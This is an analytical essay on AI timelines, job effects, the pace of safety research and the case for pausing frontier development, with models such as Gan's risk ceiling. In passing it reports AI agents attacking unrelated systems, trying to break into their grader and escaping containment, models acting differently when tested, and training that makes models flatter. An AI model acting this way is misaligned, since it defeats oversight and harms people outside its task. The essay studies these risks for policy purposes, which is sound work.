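Studies published in 2026 differ on whether AI is already reducing employment among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

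These results are weak evidence of how quickly workers and employers can adjust. Employers who expect to need fewer people often stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, so total employment can look healthy while beginners struggle to find work. The studies also measure the effects of models employers were already using, which are weaker than the newest ones. A small fall in employment could mean either that people adjust easily or that they have had little to adjust to so far.

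A better measure of adjustment is what happens to people who leave a shrinking occupation. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay, even though the decline was small and took almost three years.

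The speed at which jobs disappear matters as much as the number lost. Suppose 3% of the people in an occupation retire each year and employers replace none of them. After ten years the occupation is 26% smaller and nobody has lost a job. If AI eliminates a quarter of the jobs in two years, only 6% of the original workforce retires in that time, and another 19% have to find other work. Bernardi and colleagues fear that such a sudden disruption could cause unrest that is harder to deal with than the first stages of automation would have been.

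### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to adapt gradually because AI will spread gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they argue that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades, as those of electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. They distinguish between a new AI method, the products that apply it, and the spread of those products through society. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms' eventual adoption of the tool.

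They argue that progress is limited in speed at every stage. A law firm can't rely on a tool that occasionally invents a court case, so a product may need years of work after the model behind it first looks impressive. Widespread adoption is slower still, because organisations have to change how they work. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, when owners stopped arranging machines around a central steam engine and redesigned the whole building.

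In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that invention is also limited, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Better systems depend on people using the existing ones, which is part of why self-driving cars took decades. Narayanan also warns against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it, this adds between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points to labour productivity.

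Evidence from the wider economy still fits this view. Todd found no large effects on output or employment, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only about 0.1% of world output. The limit on invention looks weaker than it did in 2025, because models have proved famous theorems without anyone first having to adopt a product. Learning by doing may still be necessary for tasks with no clear answer.

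Faster AI research need not transform the economy quickly. Suppose a new method takes one year to invent, three to turn into a reliable product and fifteen to spread, for a total of 19 years. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls only to 18.1 years. To shorten it much further, AI would have to speed up the other two stages, for example by redesigning a firm's work or by doing the work itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen quickly, partly because laws and habits also have to change.

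### Dangers that do not have to spread first

In the same example, a danger that requires only the invention arrives after about five weeks instead of a year. A small group of criminals can use a new model the day they get access, without retraining a workforce or asking a regulator. An AI company can also use its own inventions before it releases them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab. The slow spread of AI through law firms and factories would do little to delay superintelligence in that scenario.

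Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about attackers. In 2026 they restated their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified exceptional restrictions on what companies may release. They answered that their argument about slow diffusion applies to the economy, while the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society has prepared.

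For this risk they want resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is the early internet. When computer worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Developers made browsers and operating systems safer, and companies paid people to report flaws. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders knew their own systems better. They acknowledge that the change was rough and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

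They think exceptional restrictions would gain little time because open-weight models are only months behind. To keep a capability scarce, governments would have to control more and more research and software, and one cheaper training method could still defeat the effort. Toner argues much the same, though she puts more value on a delay of a few months. The value of a short delay depends on what defenders do with it. Seven extra months would help a software company that is already fixing flaws, but not a hospital that hasn't started.

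The comparison with earlier security tools is less reassuring after the December test. Those tools find individual flaws, while GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way through an entire network. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring gradual change over decades partly because institutions are slow, but resilience depends on those same institutions. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt AI in its daily work is unlikely to overhaul its security within one adaptation buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem when they describe the US government as poor at the patient, coordinated policymaking that resilience requires. Relying on central suppliers would help, since a company that runs software for a thousand hospitals can fix the software for all of them at once, as browser makers did with encryption. But an attacker who breaks into that company could also reach all thousand hospitals.

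## How long safety research takes and what a slowdown would add

Better passwords and backups protect organisations from people who misuse AI, but they are much less effective against misaligned AI. Researchers don't know how long it will take to learn to align a system more capable than people. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of work on the most capable models, would give them more time, but how much that would help depends on how quickly safety research progresses.

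### What more people can speed up

A hundred researchers can test a model for a hundred kinds of bad behaviour at once. Other work has to happen in order. Researchers can't study how a model deceives its users until some model is able to, and they can't observe six months of a system's behaviour in less than six months. Roughly,

time needed = sequential work + divisible work / number of teams.

Suppose a project would take one team five years, and two of those years are work that must be done in sequence. Ten teams could finish it in 2.3 years, and a hundred teams would still need just over two.

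McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects more researchers to help because they can work on different parts of the problem at once, though each may achieve less as the field grows. Experiments also become more relevant as advanced AI gets closer, since early work may be on a design that nobody ends up using.

Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not deceive people to any significant degree or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment was therefore like studying human psychology in bacteria. Models can now do these things, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei has an interest in this argument, since he heads a company that kept building models in the meantime. The argument is also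 only partly right, because one of the most widely used safety methods began with simulated robots that posed no danger.

### Two methods from first paper to leading models

That method is learning from human feedback. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI applied it to a small language model in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying developers, and it released ChatGPT that November.

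The second method is to look for concepts inside a model. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the model is representing. In September 2022 Anthropic's researchers used tiny networks to show how this happens. A year later they separated the mixed signals of a very small language model into thousands of recognisable features, and in May 2024 they found millions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in commercial use. In September 2025 Anthropic used such features in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, partly to check whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

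| Stage | Learning from human feedback | Finding concepts inside a model |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | June 2017 | September 2022 |
| Small language model | September 2019 | October 2023 |
| Larger language model | September 2020 | May 2024 |
| Use with a leading model | January 2022 | September 2025 |
| Total | 4 years 7 months | 3 years |

More staff would have shortened both histories only partly, because nobody could try human feedback on GPT-2 before OpenAI built it in 2019, and researchers learned from each stage what to fix in the next. A variation on an existing method can be much quicker. In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces some of the human judges with a model that judges answers against written principles. Three months later, it released its first Claude model, which used the method.

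Neither method was finished when developers adopted it. Human judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their choices learn to flatter. The features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave researchers some evidence about what the model was representing, but no guarantee that they had found everything important. It therefore took three to five years to get a useful but incomplete tool into a leading model, and solving alignment would probably take longer. The estimate also comes from two methods that succeeded, so it leaves out the many ideas that failed.

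### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and the company promised it 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check it thoroughly, and have many copies of it do the rest of the research.

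The team published its first main result that December, on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligence. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, but usually not as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. *Fortune* later reported that the team had never received the promised 20%.

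The team lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years, so its end is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether four years is enough. Its original deadline was July 2027, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher that same year. Lifland and colleagues at the project wrote in November that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position.

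### The size of the field

A count posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers was growing by roughly 21% a year, which doubles it in a little under four years. Training compute has grown much faster, increasing fivefold a year.

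The count is out of date and probably too low. It leaves out many academics whose work is relevant, and the largest companies don't publish how many of their staff work on safety. Headcount also matters less if each researcher now directs a group of AI agents. Still, people need time to become good at research. Someone who starts a doctorate in early 2027 will finish around 2032, so training new specialists helps mainly if the danger arrives in the 2030s or later. Companies that want more safety researchers in 2027 have to move people from other work.

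### AI systems as safety researchers

AI companies hope that AI will do most of the safety research. Models already write code for safety experiments and read far more transcripts of other models' behaviour than people could. Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Even allowing for those plans, Lifland does not think people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

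One objection is that the same AI also speeds up work on capabilities. If it makes both kinds of research five times as fast, dangerous systems arrive sooner and safety researchers are no better prepared for them. They may even be worse prepared if more of their work has to wait for people. Suppose that safety and capability research both need 36 months, but people have to do 12 months of the safety work and only 6 months of the capability work themselves:

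| Speed of AI's share of the work | Safety research takes | Capability research takes | Safety is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 36 months | 36 months | 0 months |
| 3 times as fast | 20 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 10 times as fast | 14.4 months | 9 months | 5.4 months |

If the 12 and the 6 were exchanged, safety research would finish first. This is conceivable, because capability research has to wait for long training runs and safety research often does not. But there are two reasons to expect people to remain the bottleneck for longer in safety research than in capability research. A developer can usually tell from a test score whether a model has become more capable, while a model that has become better at hiding its intentions may look the same as one that has become safer. The *TASTE* experiment also found that a leading model was barely better than chance at choosing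 between proposals for safety research.

Companies can respond by giving safety a larger share of their AI labour and computing power, but they also have to trust the AI that does the work. A misaligned system might produce convincing research that leaves a flaw in its successor, and people would have to check the results faster than they can now. Until researchers can align models reliably, companies depend on containing them in isolated computer environments and monitoring what they do, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. These precautions reduce the damage from a misaligned model but do not align it, and they may stop working on a model that is cleverer than its monitors.

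### Danger per month and danger per advance

A slowdown gives researchers more time, but it also exposes people to existing dangers for longer. Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of being in a given situation, such as having AI of a certain capability in use. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to something new, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody has seen.

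Suppose a company makes five advances, each with a step hazard of 2%, and stays two months at each level with a state hazard of 0.5% a month. Risks this small can be added with little error, so the steps contribute about 10% and the waiting 5%, for a total of 15%. If the company stays six months at each level, the steps still contribute 10% but the waiting contributes 15%, for a total of 25%. The slowdown lowers the total risk only if the extra 20 months of safety research cut that 25% by more than two-fifths, to below 15%. If they halve it, the total falls to 12.5%.

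McAleese used the distinction in 2022 to ask whether humanity should want superintelligence sooner or later. He treated its creation as one large step and guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He also guessed that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. On these guesses, each year of delay lowers the risk by about one percentage point.

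He weighed this against the other dangers people face while they wait, using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from many of these dangers, so delaying it could leave them exposed for longer.

| Effect of delaying superintelligence by a year | Change in existential risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One more year of alignment research | 1 lower |
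| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural risks | 0.0001 higher |
| The same plus nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.003 higher |
| Engineered pandemics and other new technologies, if spread evenly over a century | 0.08 higher |

State hazards such as nuclear war are about 300 times too small to justify hurrying. The risk in the last row, from other new technologies, is more serious. McAleese puts it at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and concludes that if it is higher than AI's or rising, building superintelligence sooner might be safer. Averaged over the century, one year of this risk is still only a twelfth of the benefit he expects from a year of research. But new technologies also bring step hazards, and the danger may be concentrated in a few years. If a cheap way to make pandemics appeared in 2035, an aligned superintelligence in 2034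 might save a great many people who would die if it came in 2036. McAleese would prefer to slow all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, though he admits this takes a lot of coordination.

McAleese's estimate of one percentage point is a guess, and he requires it to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for the comparison with nuclear war but not for the one with new technologies, because at 0.1 percentage points the two sides would be about equal. He also treated AI as harmless until superintelligence arrives, an assumption that was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now.

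### Gan's model of a risk ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies both hazards to AI itself. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a regulator promises that the danger will never exceed a fixed ceiling. The regulator also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could have caught up by then.

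At any moment, the danger per month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^−S,

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by about 0.69, the danger halves. Knowledge gained on an early model continues to protect people from later ones.

The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe in any month spent at the limit. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57. If a company gave all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and

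5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17.2 months,

with the small difference due to rounding. At full speed, development would take 18 months. The deadline adds 12, which makes 30 months available. The research fits, but a company that spent all its computing power on safety would never build the final model.

Gan proposes that the company spend the first 12 months on safety research, developing nothing new and serving no customers. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the company can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. It finishes in month 30, a year late. The risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

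The 8% is for a case in which safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main estimate, the lowest productivity at which this plan keeps both promises. At the main estimate the risk is 2%. Productivity matters more than anything else in the model:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's main estimate | Least time for 5.8 halvings | Can a regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
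| 200% | 8.6 months | Yes |
| 100% | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, just |
| 57% | 30 months | Unknown between 57% and 69% |
| 50% | 34 months | No |
| 25% | 69 months | No |

A regulator has to announce the rules without knowing which row applies. Below 57%, no allocation of computing power can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, so the regulator would have to give up one of them.

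### Which of Gan's numbers are judgements

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan took five figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75%, the number of leading companies, the year a rival would need to catch up, and a 40% risk of catastrophe if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. To calculate the productivity of safety research from the 40%, Gan assumed such a system would work like a 12-month pause at the start. The 2.9 months therefore come from a judgement about a policy nobody has tried and an assumption about how it would work.

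Other inputs are illustrative, including computing power that doubles every six months and an even split between state and step hazard. Gan also assumes strongly diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 100%, a 20-fold increase, cuts the time per halving only from about 8 months to 2.9.

Many people would put the danger far below 75%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, for slightly different questions. A lower figure would not change the 17.2 months, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. That adjustment is also a choice, and if the ceiling stayed fixed, a less dangerous final model would need fewer halvings and less time.

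The model's structure is more useful than its percentages. In the model, slowing down without learning anything can do harm. If safety research were worthless, restricting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when AI is doing much of the research. Just before then, there is still time to prevent most of the harm, but a regulator would have seen very little trouble.

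Early pauses reduce risk the most in Gan's main scenario. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The best time to pause shifts to month 9 of 18 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn on early models stops applying to later ones. Amodei's analogy with bacteria supports both assumptions, and therefore supports waiting until models are worth studying. But Gan's pause in month 9 still comes before most of the danger, and a company has to recognize when it has reached the right time to pause.

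### Pauses and delays in 2026

AI companies began to slow down in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing part of its training of leading models and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. A model called Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber attacks, and a group of OpenAI's agents had got out of control in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. He fears that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

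OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after an agent escaped from its isolated environment. This pause also covered testing of its most capable models. During it, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should be required to present structured evidence of safety before they continue any reinforcement learning on a leading model. OpenAI concedes that these safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

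Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to improve future models.

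Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would continue their other work in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout takeoff, because each new generation of models would have to wait before helping to build the next. It would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

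In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a law with a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. By Lifland's estimate, that would delay the first of the two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions from the AI Futures Project's model, which badly underestimated progress in 2026. Even so, four weeks is far shorter than the year in Gan's scenario, and five months is less than half of it. Most of the benefit of the six-week delay probably comes from the security and alignment work itself.

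### Proposals for a shared limit

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

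They suggest measuring perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model's prediction of the next fragment of text is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss", which falls as predictions improve. Developers can measure loss before the further training that makes a model useful.

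Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure the week before Altman and Brockman's post. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to him on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, companies could easily game it, and a company that had reached the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. Laws that count training compute already have a similar problem with reasoning models.

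Loss has also begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use OpenAI's published results for 13 models on text from its own codebase to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. If companies had set a limit 0.1 below their current loss, they would have reached it in four and a half years at the old rate, but in less than eight months at the new one. A limit that looked generous when companies agreed on it could therefore take effect before the safeguards were ready. Stopping companies at that point is the purpose of a limit, so the more likely failure is that companies under pressure would raise it.

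Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research than wait for models to reach a threshold. A cap would avoid having to judge how dangerous a model is, which nobody can yet do reliably. But it would also restrict harmless research, and somebody would have to decide what counts as research.

### Whether rivals would catch up

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. This is Amodei's main reason for rejecting a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position.

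How long a leader can pause before its rival catches up depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a strategy for two competing companies in which the one behind always goes at full speed, while the leader moves a certain distance beyond what current safety methods can handle and then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. If the leader is six months ahead and safety research moves half as fast as capabilities do, the pause gains three months' worth of safety progress. After that, the two companies are level and each has to trust the other to hold back.

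Agreement among American companies has become easier to imagine. The same paper notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported Amodei's September call for pacing. It also notes that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government help.

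China is the harder case. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting chip sales, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. But he doubts that Anthropic can race towards superintelligence and set a good example at the same time, because its speed also pushes others to hurry. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

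Amodei and Lifland differ mostly on how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could make a large difference, and an American lead plus chip controls might just provide them. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, more than any lead could provide. The history of human feedback is closer to Lifland's view. Gan's figure of 17.2 months is closer to Amodei's, but it rests on the AI Futures Project's own guesses. If Lifland is right, a slowdown by the US alone would use up the American lead and reduce the risk only somewhat.

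### Whether anyone could check

An agreement to slow down does little good if a company or country can break it in secret. Inspectors can in principle distinguish training a model from running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, since both involve training models and studying the results. A complete pause would be easier to enforce than Gan's ceiling, because inspectors would have to confirm that nobody is using computing power to improve models, rather than measure the danger itself, which nobody can do with any precision.

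Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to do this, and the White House accord encourages similar steps. Evaluators could notice research that doesn't show up in a data centre's electricity use. But Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that evaluators also need the right to publish what they find.

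Checking gets harder the longer a slowdown lasts, because training costs keep falling, as Toner described. With chips providing 1.49 times as much computing per dollar and software becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $11 million in three years. Inspectors who had been watching five companies might then have to watch hundreds. McAleese also worries about having more developers, because poorer ones may have no safety team and cooperation is harder among more competitors.

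Chips that companies don't use during a slowdown are also still available afterwards. If everyone switched them back to AI research on the same day, takeoff could be faster and more dangerous than it would have been without the pause. Gan's plan avoids this by holding development to its original speed after the pause, but a company would have to obey that rule when it had the most to gain from breaking it.

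Slowing research on algorithms and the production of chips would keep the number of possible developers small for longer. It would also affect many people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Checking compliance with a slowdown of a year or two is probably feasible within the US, because chips are already concentrated in a few companies. A ten-year slowdown would need hardware controls that governments have not yet designed or agreed on.

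### What people would lose by waiting

AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and a slowdown would delay these benefits. If it delayed a cure by a year, people whom the cure could have saved would die in that year. This harm is concrete to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

Gan calculates a narrower cost, the value that customers lose. In the plan that starts with a year of safety research, they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as in the main estimate, a plan with seven and a half months of initial research would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1% and leave a risk of 8%. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore save customers a lot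 of money.

The usual reply is that a catastrophe would destroy the benefits altogether. Suppose advanced AI would bring people 50 good years if nothing went wrong, and a slowdown would remove the first of them. The slowdown would then remove 2% of the benefits, so with a 10% risk of catastrophe, it is worthwhile if it lowers that risk to about 8%. This calculation leaves out everyone who might live after those 50 years, and including them would make waiting look better. It also assumes that a year's delay is equally bad for everyone, which someone with a terminal illness could reasonably dispute.

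## Choosing measures when the arrival date is uncertain

Legislators, funders and AI companies have to choose some measures over others before anybody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. They can assign a probability to each possible date, rather than settle on one, and work out how likely each measure is to be ready in time. This can change which measure looks best.

### The chance of being ready

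A measure is in time if it takes effect before the point of no return, which may come well before the danger itself. Therefore

chance of being ready = probability that the danger arrives later than lead time + gap.

Here the formula for the latest start date uses a range of arrival dates instead of a known one. Suppose the gap is two years and governments need eight years to set up an international inspection agency. The agency will be ready in time only if the danger is more than ten years away.

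Two simple distributions show how much the forecast matters. In one, the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 25 years from now. Fifteen of those 20 years come after year ten, so the agency has a 75% chance of being ready. If governments start five years late, the agency won't be ready until year 15, and the chance falls to 50%.

The other distribution is exponential with a median of two years. The chance that the danger has not arrived halves every two years, so after t years it is 2^(−t/2). A median this short is worth testing because Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Ten years is five halvings, so the agency has a 3% chance of being in time. An amendment to an existing law that takes one year is in time only if the danger is more than three years away, which has a 35% chance.

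| Measure, with a two-year gap | Equally likely from 5 to 25 years | Exponential, median two years | Even odds on the two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year measure | 100% | 35% | 68% |
| Three-year measure | 100% | 18% | 59% |
| Five-year measure | 90% | 9% | 49% |
| Eight-year measure | 75% | 3% | 39% |
| Eight-year measure begun five years late | 50% | 0.6% | 25% |

The gap matters much more if the danger is close. With a median of two years and a gap of two years, even a measure that took effect today would have only a 50% chance of being in time. Removing the gap doubles the one-year measure's chance to 71%. On the 5-to-25-year distribution, removing it raises the eight-year measure's chance only from 75% to 85%. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* proposes measuring timelines to the date when people will make the most important decisions. Forecasting that date would make a separate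 estimate of the gap mostly unnecessary, though the date is probably no easier to forecast than AGI.

### Why the order of measures changes

Under the 5-to-25-year distribution, governments can delay the one-year measure by two years and still be certain of finishing it in time. Each year they delay the eight-year measure lowers the chance of finishing it in time by five percentage points, so they should start that measure first. Under the exponential distribution, a year's delay lowers the chance by ten points for the one-year measure and by only one point for the eight-year measure, which had so little chance to begin with. In that case, governments should start the one-year measure first.

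The forecast can also decide which measure to choose if a government can afford only one. Suppose the inspection agency would prevent three times as much harm as the amendment, provided it was ready. Counting the amendment's benefit as 1, the expected benefits are:

| Forecast | Amendment (one year) | Inspection agency (eight years) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely from 5 to 25 years | 1.00 | 2.25 |
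| Exponential, median two years | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Even odds on the two distributions | 0.68 | 1.17 |

If the two forecasts are equally likely, the agency is still the better choice, even though it would almost certainly be late if the shorter forecast were right. The government would have to be at least 83% confident in the shorter forecast for the amendment to be better. So thinking that AI will probably arrive soon is not by itself a reason to drop every slow project. The choice also depends on how much more the slow project would achieve, which is often the least certain number.

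Under an exponential forecast, the expected wait also stays the same however much time has passed. If five years passed without the danger arriving, somebody who still believed the forecast would again give the eight-year agency a 3% chance and again decide not to start. In practice most people would begin to doubt the forecast, but by then they would have lost five years.

### The cost of starting too early or too late

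Starting early makes sense if

probability that waiting makes the measure late × cost of being late

is larger than

probability that waiting makes no difference × cost of preparing too soon.

Waiting five years to start on the inspection agency changes whether it is ready in time only if the danger arrives between 10 and 15 years from now. If the danger comes earlier, the agency would be late even if governments started now. On the 5-to-25-year distribution, the probability of arrival between 10 and 15 years is 25%, so governments should start now if being late would be more than three times as bad as preparing too soon. On the exponential distribution, the probability is 2.6%, and being late would have to be about 38 times as bad.

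The cost of being late is only the harm the measure would have prevented, so a threshold of 38 times can be hard to meet even when the danger is a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as early preparation, and the measure would lower its probability by one percentage point, being late costs ten times as much as preparing too soon. That ratio justifies starting now under the longer forecast but not under the shorter one.

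The research organisation RAND sets out both sides of this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards. If governments prepare and it comes in 2050 instead, they will have paid early for testing laboratories and technical staff that are useful anyway. However, badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and keep people from using AI for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. RAND also warns that the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early can justify almost any precaution, because there is always some small chance of catastrophe to point to.

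Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about over-regulation. She thinks the harm it does is tiny compared with that of too little regulation, and that a badly aimed rule will often just slow AI down, which she considers a mistake in the safer direction. She also thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last an extremely long time. Her argument is most convincing for rules whose main drawback is delay. But a rule that stopped hospitals from using AI to find flaws in their own software could make them less safe, and a rule that only two companies could afford to follow would concentrate power.

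### What should prompt action

RAND recommends basing each type of policy on a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown able to do, without waiting for companies to sell it. A model that can help somebody design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need access to models before release and people who can test them. For these measures, RAND advises assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared for a dangerous capability is much worse than building a testing laboratory too soon.

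RAND proposes adjusting job policies in response to measured changes in employment and wages, because labour markets usually take years to change and governments can track the changes. But governments need to prepare their responses beforehand. If a government waits for mass unemployment before it designs a benefits system, people will go without help while it legislates. RAND adds that retraining might not be enough if AI automated many kinds of office work at once, because there might be no comparable jobs to move into.

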